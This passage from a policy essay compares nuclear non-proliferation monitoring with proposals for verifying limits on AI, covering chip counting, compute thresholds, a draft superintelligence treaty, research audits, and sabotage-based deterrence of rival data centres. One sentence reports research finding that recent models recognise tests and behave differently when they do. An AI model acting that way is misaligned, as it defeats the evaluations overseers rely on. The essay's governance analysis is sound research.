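An expected 0.40 undetected attempts means a 33 per cent chance of at least one. In the fastest scenario, investing in detection hardly helps, because concealment overtakes detection only about four months later than it would have otherwise. If more states also try because concealment is far ahead, the expected number in that scenario rises to 1.44, or 0.90 with the investment. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would then do better to control the technology itself, or to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

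The model is meant to organise the problem, not to predict the future. Its starting scores and rate of secret attempts were chosen by judgement. The slowest scenario assumes that AI models level off at about the ability of a good graduate student, a level they have already passed. But the faster growth rates come from general progress in computing and AI, and nobody has measured how much that progress helps to hide an enrichment plant.

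The model also gives each secret attempt only one chance of detection, whereas a real programme runs that risk every year. If the minimum chance of 10 per cent applied every year, 83 per cent of 17-year programmes would still be detected. AI would have to make programmes much shorter, as well as harder to detect, to keep the risk as low as the model assumes.

Montgomery doubts that new technology will change the balance much. He borrows the term "quasi-homeostasis" from the political scientist Robert Jervis for a system in which people react to each change in ways that reduce its effect. For example, governments strengthened export controls after discovering Iraq's programme and again after exposing the Khan network. He also notes that 3D-printed centrifuges would give off as much heat as ordinary ones, and heat probably helped outsiders find a secret North Korean enrichment site at Kangson.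 But he does not assume AI will be good at detection. In one trial, a machine-learning system searching news articles failed to spot known proliferation risks.

Allison and Herzog reply that Montgomery's lessons come from specialised hardware that states struggled to adopt. General-purpose AI is already in wide commercial use, so most governments could find people who know how to use it. They compare this to Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists formed the core of the army's drone operations.

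Both sides expect detection to improve after a crisis, so they disagree largely about whether it would improve in time. After the discoveries in Iraq in 1991, the IAEA took six years to approve the Additional Protocol. A similar delay would be just about tolerable in Allison and Herzog's slowest scenario and far too long in their fastest.

### Unable, unwilling or afraid of getting caught?

Debs and Monteiro (2016) argue in *Nuclear Politics* that a government needs both a reason to want nuclear weapons and an opportunity to get them. Governments without the bomb may have been unable to build it, may not have wanted it, or may have feared how other states would respond if they discovered a weapons program. Each explanation fits some cases but not others.

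| Explanation | Facts that fit | Facts that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of capacity | Iraq and Libya spent years on enrichment and produced almost nothing | Canada, West Germany and Sweden could have built a bomb, while Pakistan and North Korea succeeded despite poor management |
| Lack of desire | Most states that considered a bomb never started a dedicated programme | South Korea, Taiwan, Iraq and Libya all made serious attempts |
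| Monitoring with enforcement | South Korea and Taiwan stopped after the United States discovered their work | Sweden stopped before full inspections began, South Africa disarmed without foreign governments knowing how many bombs it had, and Pakistan succeeded despite early discovery |

Lack of desire probably kept more states from building nuclear weapons than any other factor, since most of the 21 never went beyond considering a bomb. But some of those governments may have lost interest because they expected to be caught and punished, or because inspections reassured them about a neighbour. If so, counting them as cases of lack of desire understates the effect of monitoring, and historians cannot say by how much.

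Monitoring made the clearest difference in the few countries, such as Taiwan, that tried hard to build a weapon and depended on a government willing to act against the programme. It mattered much less where other governments tolerated the programme, as in Pakistan, or feared that acting would start a war, as in North Korea.

Monitoring was more effective because states' lack of capacity gave it more time to work. Some of the programmes it caught would probably have escaped detection if they had been better run.

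## Does AI have anything like fissile material that could be monitored?

In the Nth Country Experiment, designing a bomb took far less work than making the plutonium for it would have. People often conclude from this that where knowledge spreads easily, governments should control the scarce physical input. Several proposals for limiting dangerous AI apply this rule to computer chips.

Fissile material is unusually well suited to monitoring. Baker points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that uranium and plutonium are easier to track because they are rare and radioactive. Inspectors can also weigh them, and nobody can build a nuclear weapon without one or the other. An AI equivalent would have to be scarce, visible, countable and necessary. There are five main candidates.

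| Candidate | Scarce? | Visible? | Countable? | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes, few companies make them | Only in large numbers | Yes, from the factory onwards | Yes, with current methods |
| Large data centres | Yes | Yes | Yes | For training the largest models |
| Model weights | Not after publication | No | No | Yes, to run a model |
| Skilled people | Yes, for now | Partly | Roughly | Less as AI takes over research |
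| Research ideas | No | Only when someone publishes or uses them | No | Yes, for progress |

### Chips and data centres

Developers train the leading AI models on thousands of specialised chips. Only a few companies, such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, can manufacture the most advanced ones, so authorities could count new chips as they leave the factory. Counting individual chips would also avoid the errors that arise when inspectors measure plutonium at a large reprocessing plant. But chips give off no radiation that would help inspectors find them, and a few would fit in an ordinary office.

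Large numbers of chips are much harder to hide. According to Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. A training run of 10^27 operations would have needed at least 200,000 newer chips. Data centres of that size use a lot of electricity, and outsiders can see them being built.

A small error in counting chips could still matter. Transformer quotes an estimate that OpenAI alone had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. If inspectors lost track of 1 per cent of that number, the missing 5,000 chips could perform roughly 1.6 × 10^25 operations in three months, about a sixth of the 10^26 operations that some AI rules use as a threshold.

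Finding the chips is also not enough, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers. Enrichment plants pose a similar problem, but inspectors there can sample the product. At a data centre, they have to find out what the chips are calculating.

### Weights that anyone can copy

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. Some developers publish their weights, and after that nobody can recall them.

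*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. It compares the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score, Claude Fable 5.1, which had done so 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true lag behind their best work could be longer.

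The size of the gap also depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how well open models handle unfamiliar work.

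Model weights resemble a bomb design in that their owner still needs hardware to use them. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up for serving it to users has 64 or more chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open models that fit on a single server or a single chip scored well below it. But the hardware to run large models is for sale and has many legitimate uses, and someone with the weights can skip the expense of training.

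### People and ideas

Nuclear programmes depended on people with rare skills, and so does AI research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) reports estimates of how many people could help advance the leading models. They range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the top companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable. Authorities could interview that many people, or at least identify most of them.

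But AI systems are taking over some of the researchers' work. By August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, according to the company's own measure, described in Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Unlike scientists, AI systems can be copied, and they cannot emigrate or meet a foreign intelligence officer. Scher expects a secret project to eventually need only chips. Skilled people would then no longer be a bottleneck, and counting chips would matter more.

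Ideas are the hardest of the five to control. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists ways they travel from American companies to Chinese ones, including blog posts, spies and conversations at house parties in San Francisco. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the American lead.

Testing an idea requires chips, but often very few. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would need more chips to find out which of its ideas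 were useful.

### What inspectors would check

Baker's proposal covers only the training of AI models on industrial numbers of specialised chips. He suggests building a mechanism into each chip that could show whether its owner was following the rules. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the mechanisms were present and that nobody had tampered with them. By his rough calculations, direct inspection costs would be similar to or lower than those of nuclear safeguards if the rules covered only the largest users.

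He expects companies and governments to worry about secrecy, cost and the lack of precedents, and argues that governments managed comparable problems in nuclear arms control. For instance, nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, which are at least as sensitive as the address of a data centre. But his conclusion depends on engineers first developing chip mechanisms that protect the owner's data at a reasonable price. He also wants governments to start with a limited system and expand it, as the IAEA did after starting with small reactors.

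In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence (AI smarter than humans at every mental task), published a much stricter plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

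To enforce these limits, the coalition would first have to find the chips that already exist, using sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity use, intelligence and short-notice inspections. It would track new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At monitored sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need continuous physical access until engineers had built reliable monitoring mechanisms into the chips.

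The draft would also restrict research, because better methods can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. Inspectors would check whether each approved training run used only methods on an agreed list. A new method would be a sign that someone had done forbidden research.

Scher's 2026 study examines how to verify limits on research. It lists 28 measures without testing them, and leaves open which research governments should ban. For known AI companies, Scher favours automated checks. An AI system could read a company's code and report only apparent violations, so inspectors would not see the company's other secrets. Resident auditors could also work inside the companies, as US government inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978.

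To detect secret projects, Scher would rely mostly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, which also found most of the secret nuclear programmes. He suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers' families and paying for information. The US financial regulator already pays for information, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But he thinks AI research would be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, and that secret data centres are the hardest problem.

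The treaty's chip limits and research rules depend on each other. The treaty allows 16 chips, but eight would have been enough to develop half of the innovations in Barnett's study, so a small team could break the research rules without breaking the chip rules. The team would then have trouble using its discoveries, because inspectors would recognise a new method on any large monitored cluster. This remains an obstacle as long as a dangerous model needs a large cluster.

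### A threshold that has to keep falling

A significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kilograms, and the IAEA can plan its inspections around that figure year after year because better accounting or programming does not reduce it. The number of operations needed to train a given AI model, however, keeps falling. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

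Suppose that rate continues. After t years, a developer could match a model that takes 10^26 operations today with

10^26 / 6^t

operations. After two years this is 10^26 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24. The table also shows roughly how many H100s could do the training in 90 days, assuming that each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed for 90 days | Status under the 2025 draft treaty |
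|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | Banned |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | Banned |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 | Banned |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | Allowed with approval |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 25 | Allowed with approval |

The compute needed for the training would fall below the treaty's threshold for a ban after about two years and seven months. After three and a half years, 16 H100s could complete the training in a year outside any monitored site. The run would still be illegal without approval, but inspectors would no longer have the main physical sign of it.

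Real progress may not follow this formula. According to research that Scher cites, some of the most important improvements bring different benefits at different scales, so a small cluster might not gain the full factor of six. A research ban would also be meant to slow improvement, and the coalition could lower its limits, but each reduction would subject more ordinary computer users to inspection. The drafters wrote that the agreement would be sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, and that advances in AI would make it less effective.

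Some of this has already happened to laws with higher thresholds. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold could miss some capable models, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported a California AI law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25.

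An anonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*). A rule that starts at 10^26 operations would miss most of these models, but the draft treaty's ban starts at 10^24 and could still cover them. Another commenter pointed out that the word "most" does not rule out the largest Claude models having used more. Even a run of 10^25 operations would occupy about 3,200 H100s for three months, and a cluster that size is too large to keep in a home.

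### Could inspectors measure the model instead?

If compute is an unreliable guide to what a model can do, regulators could try to measure the model more directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss means better predictions.

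Kaplan objected that loss doesn't measure the effect of the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. According to his figures in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of abilities. The later o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A limit on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

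Kaplan preferred a combination of ability tests, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early attempt at such an audit, shows how hard it is for auditors to share what they learn. METR had access to the company's internal information and could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Governments that distrust each other would need to see more of the evidence than METR could publish.

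Another possibility is to limit how much compute a company uses to make its models more capable, leaving the rest for safety research and customers. This requires a definition of capability work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, recommend counting doubtful cases as capability work and ignoring anything that uses little compute. Ignoring small uses would make compute easier to track, but Barnett's finding suggests it would also exempt many of the experiments that produce new methods.

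### Chip controls in 2026

US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China give some evidence of how well governments can control chips. But a company can use a chip without possessing it, and Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 therefore requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Nuclear export controls never had to deal with this problem, because a state must possess plutonium to make a weapon from it.

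The rule may have a large effect. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to these data centres entirely. The gap that Raschka measured could then widen. This is only a forecast, and the company has an interest in how people see the controls. But it fits McCandlish's view, which IT之家 also reports, that compute remains an important foundation of AI research even though many recent gains have come from better methods.

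Some chips also cross borders illegally. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News. thezvi's newsletter *AI #197* passes on reports that Huang mostly claimed not to know or remember things. His testimony is therefore good evidence that smuggling happens, but it does little to establish the scale.

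Nuclear inspectors can start from a state's declaration of its nuclear material, but no comparable inventory of the world's AI chips exists, and millions have already left the factory. If an AI agreement began today, its inspectors would therefore have the same trouble accounting for old stocks that nuclear inspectors would have in countries with large arsenals.

### The experiment again, with a control group

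The Livermore experiment tested what capable beginners could do with public information. Researchers now test whether an AI model lets beginners do more, and they compare two groups, which the Livermore experiment did not. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, novices usually work through a simulation of the main steps of a dangerous task, some with a model and some without, and the researchers measure how much the model raises their success rate.

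Anthropic ran a trial of this kind before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had the model scored 63 per cent, each plus or minus 13 points. Like the Livermore experiment, the trial tested plans that nobody carried out.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks that resembled part of the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. About 5 per cent of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of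 the group without it, a difference of one person.

The participants with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have been slightly harmful or very helpful. Together the two trials fit MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about tacit knowledge, because AI's benefit was clear in planning but not in laboratory work.

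Both trials used models from the first half of 2025. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the weak laboratory result may not hold for them. Hong and colleagues published their trial in February 2026, about six months after it ended. At the pace Raschka measured, people could by then have downloaded an open model as good as those it tested.

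## How far does the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI hold?

Inspectors could count chips much as they count nuclear material, at least for now. But governments would first have to agree to the counting, and then somebody would have to act on the results. Many objections to the nuclear comparison are about these political steps.

### What researchers have taken from it

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them by the problem they address.

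| Problem | Nuclear precedent | A lesson that researchers drew |
|---|---|---|
| Governing a new technology early | Wartime secrecy, first plans for international control | Secrets leaked even from Los Alamos, so developers should not leave safety research until the last moment |
| Rivalry between states | Arms races and deterrence | Closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous |
| International agreements | The IAEA and arms control treaties | Governments should borrow some of the IAEA's functions, not copy it whole |
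| Safety rules within a country | Regulation of nuclear power | Developers should have to show that risks are below a set limit |

Hatz argues that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons can be instructive, although critics often say they are too great for the comparison to be useful. A researcher who works out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI has learned something about AI. The comparison also supplies concepts such as deterrence and makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took similar ones seriously. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise recommends Cold War writing on deterrence, provided readers keep its limits in mind.

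The review shows how researchers use the comparison, but it doesn't test whether their lessons are right. Hatz also left out works that made no recommendations or did not examine a nuclear case closely, so authors who thought the comparison worthless were less likely to be included. A difference between nuclear weapons and AI is instructive only if we know why the nuclear policy worked, which historians still dispute.

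### The great powers kept their bombs

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, while its other members agreed not to acquire them. A strict AI treaty would have to begin by restraining the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI.

The closest nuclear precedent is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. It would have given an international body control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, according to one of the studies Hatz reviewed. Andrei Gromyko, later the Soviet foreign minister, was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb. Stalin also understood that Truman would not give up his, as Robichaud recounts in Asterisk. The superpowers later cooperated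 to stop other countries getting the bomb, but they did much less to restrain themselves, and they had 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended.

Supporters of an AI treaty reply that nobody would be safe from a superintelligence that its makers could not control. A government that believed this would want every country, including its own, to show restraint. Even a government that planned to cheat would prefer everyone else to obey the treaty.

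This is a good reply if leaders share the belief, but many currently don't. The study that Hatz cites on the Baruch Plan argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. It predicts no comparable AI agreement until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

### Nobody got rich from a bomb

Governments could share nuclear power and forbid nuclear weapons because only the power stations earn money. AI is harder to divide in this way, because the same model might write software for a bank and help to design its own more dangerous successor. Robichaud points out that separating military from peaceful uses would not be enough, because safety researchers are equally worried about powerful civilian systems.

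Commercial interests also complicated nuclear controls, as in West Germany's deal with Brazil and France's with South Korea. But those deals were small compared with the AI industry. Six Gulf states alone have pledged more than $2 trillion in AI-related investments with the United States, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026).

A treaty ban would make cheating for profit less attractive, because a company that trained an illegal model could not openly sell it. But companies could still lobby against the treaty before it was adopted, and the lack of customers would not deter a government that wanted a secret model for military use.

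### Keeping the number at zero

Ten states have built nuclear weapons in eight decades, which is a success by the standards of the 1960s, but an AI treaty with the same record would be a failure if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a global catastrophe.

A limit of zero also makes cheating more rewarding. Suppose two rivals agree to keep 500 warheads each, and one secretly builds another 100. It now has 600 against 500, which changes little. If both had agreed to keep none, the same 100 warheads would give the cheater a monopoly.

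An AI limit does not have to work like this, because governments could set it well below the level they think is dangerous. A country that slightly exceeded the limit would then get only a slightly better model. It would have to keep cheating for some time to gain a decisive advantage, which would give other countries a chance to notice. The treaty might also need to last only until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely. But all this depends on a wide margin between the limit and the dangerous level, and nobody knows how wide that margin would be.

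### Where the danger begins

The IAEA can do its job because governments broadly agree on what a safe reactor is and which activities could lead to a bomb. Robichaud wrote in 2023 that no such consensus existed about AI.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares the IAEA with five existing arrangements for governing AI. It rates the agency strong on accountability because inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. AI tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. The people testing an advanced model may also be less capable than the model in the areas they are testing, a problem nuclear inspectors don't face. Rost adds that recent models can recognise tests with up to 80 per cent accuracy and behave differently when they do.

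Governments could instead choose a somewhat arbitrary limit on the compute used in training. The IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg of plutonium is also a convention. Nuclear diplomacy was often less precise than nuclear physics, as the American arguments over the words "introduce" and "possess" showed. A compute limit would also let inspectors check the hardware without judging how capable the model was.

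This answers much of the objection, but only for a while. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit as training methods improved, and would probably argue about it each time.

### Secrets in the data centre

Routine inspections of civilian reactors reveal few secrets, but a data centre may hold intelligence files, weapons research or a company's trade secrets, and a rival's inspectors would be tempted to look at them. Nuclear powers faced a similar problem when they tried to help each other with safety. According to a study Hatz cites, cooperation on the more complex safety technologies required great trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information.

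A neutral agency could inspect data centres, as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites. Engineers are also working on ways to show that nobody is using a group of chips for a forbidden training run, without revealing what the chips are doing instead. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes this work as early but promising. Such methods would help most at declared data centres and much less in ruling out hidden ones.

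### Companies in the lead

Governments ran the first bomb programmes, while private companies build the leading AI models. Rost, a single researcher making his own judgement, rated those companies' voluntary safety commitments as failing on four of his six criteria. The companies write the commitments, decide whether they have kept them and can change them at will. Rost warns that he cannot tell whether the poor result is due to the powerful technology or the weak institutions.

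Private ownership need not prevent regulation. Private companies also run nuclear power stations under licence, with government inspectors and special rules on insurance and liability. Hatz found that researchers who study domestic regulation are fairly optimistic about adapting such rules to AI. A company with a known address and a large order for chips should also be easier to inspect than a hostile foreign government.

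But the company's own government must want to inspect it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that governments may let their companies continue because they fear any interference would make them lose the race. Rival governments might then try to stop those companies themselves.

### Threatening a rival's data centres

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a country with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate everyone else, or destroy them if it lost control. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it is finished. If every country expected this, they argue, none would try to race ahead. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

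The sabotage would begin with covert action and cyberattacks, and could escalate to air strikes. Despite its name, MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat to retaliate after an attack. A country would attack first, to prevent a rival from finishing. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They hope the threat would hold for some years and push governments towards inspections and a more stable agreement.

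Critics doubt that the threat would work. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, observe that a missile launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually, so a rival might never see an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI systems doing research with no human involvement would be a clear enough warning, and that deterrence can work despite some vagueness. For instance, the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response.

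Abecassis argues that the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections a government may not know when to carry it out. He also expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. In the war games he had taken part in, neither cyberattacks nor air strikes halted AI development, though he admits this is a small sample. He would rather forbid something easier to see, such as a large concentration of chips, before anyone trains a dangerous model.

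Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, put numbers on the argument, with China as the country threatening sabotage. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gave a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives

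0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.25

Delaney describes this 25 per cent as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. By his own definitions, however, the chance of that delay is 42 per cent, the figure after the second step. The 25 per cent is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also backs down. That leaves a 17 per cent chance that China's attacks cause the delay but the United States refuses to back down, which could mean a war between nuclear powers. Delaney's inputs are guesses.

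### What the bombing of nuclear sites suggests

Hendrycks and Khoja cited Iran in September 2025, three months after the June strikes. More than a year later, Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). This is a bad precedent for a strategy that is supposed to lead to inspections. Its supporters could reply that a threat is different from an attack, and that Iran halted its organised weapons research in 2003 under pressure, without being bombed.

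The strikes on Iran also left its enriched uranium unaccounted for. Model weights could likewise survive an attack on a data centre, since the owner can keep copies elsewhere. The owner would still need chips to run them, so destroying enough hardware could matter more than it did in Iran, but an attacker would have to find most of the chips.

Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria before either was running, which supports Abecassis's preference for acting early. But an early attack is harder to justify, which is partly why President Bush refused to bomb the Syrian reactor.

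Iraq, Syria and Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them. Wildeford and Delaney note that American policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Even in the 1960s, when China was much weaker than it is now, neither superpower went through with an attack on the Chinese nuclear programme.

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reported that the strikes disrupted banking, payments and deliveries, and that they were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres. By that summer, Goldman counted at least five data centres that Iran or the United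 States had attacked.

The attacks confirm that data centres are vulnerable. An insurance executive told Goldman that little could protect them from bombs and drones. But companies can usually move the work to another site, and the Middle East Institute's *The impact of the Iran war on the Gulf's grand AI plans* expects the Gulf states to keep building. However, neither side was trying to stop the training of a dangerous model. A large training run needs thousands of chips working together, so it would probably be harder to move than a bank's records.

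Even a successful threat might not deter for long. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence could give safety research more time, but that better chips and methods would eventually undermine it. The paper also points out that an unrestrained race carries its own risk of war, so the danger of escalation does not by itself rule out deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that mutual sabotage may happen by default, but that it would be stable only if each side could see and disrupt the other's work.

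Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have proposed less aggressive strategies. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare to withstand a rival's advances without trying to slow them. This approach would avoid provoking an attack, but it seems to offer less protection against an AI system that its own developers cannot control.

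### The lessons that still apply

Robichaud advises against despairing if the first AI rules are weak. The Non-Proliferation Treaty grew from 46 members to 91 in the run-up to its 1975 conference, and India's test and the discoveries in Iraq led to stricter controls. This pattern of weak rules becoming stronger does not depend on any likeness between uranium and chips, since governments often act only after a scare.

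AI may develop on a very different timescale, though. Robichaud estimates that the nuclear rules took three decades to become strong, and several authors in Hatz's review fear that AI will develop faster than institutions can respond. A shock also does not guarantee a good agreement. After Hiroshima, governments seriously discussed handing nuclear technology to an international body, but within a few years the chance had gone. Anyone who thinks the world might not recover from the first major AI accident will want strict rules before it happens, as Abecassis does.

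Somebody has to act when a violation is discovered, and this is at least as true of AI as of nuclear weapons. Rost rated the IAEA much lower on correcting violations than on finding them, citing Iran and North Korea. Researchers disagree about who should correct violations in AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors would rely on rivals' threats, while Mazarr would rely more on restraint that both sides accept. Some sceptics think that pressure from the great powers was the main thing that limited the spread of nuclear weapons, and that inspections and export controls would have achieved little without it. If they are right, AI poses a particular difficulty, because the United States could threaten to abandon South Korea or Taiwan, but no country has similar leverage over the United States or China.

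Robichaud thinks so few states have nuclear weapons mainly because most chose not to build them, and asks whether a similar norm of caution could develop around AI. Rewards might help, as security guarantees helped persuade American allies not to build a bomb. One proposal in Hatz's review, "Chips for Peace", would offer countries a share of AI's benefits if they accepted common rules. This might persuade countries that are behind in AI, but it offers less to the leaders, which already have the benefits.

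Governments' aims also depend on what they think AI can become. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. A government with such doubts has less reason to race, but also less reason to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres.
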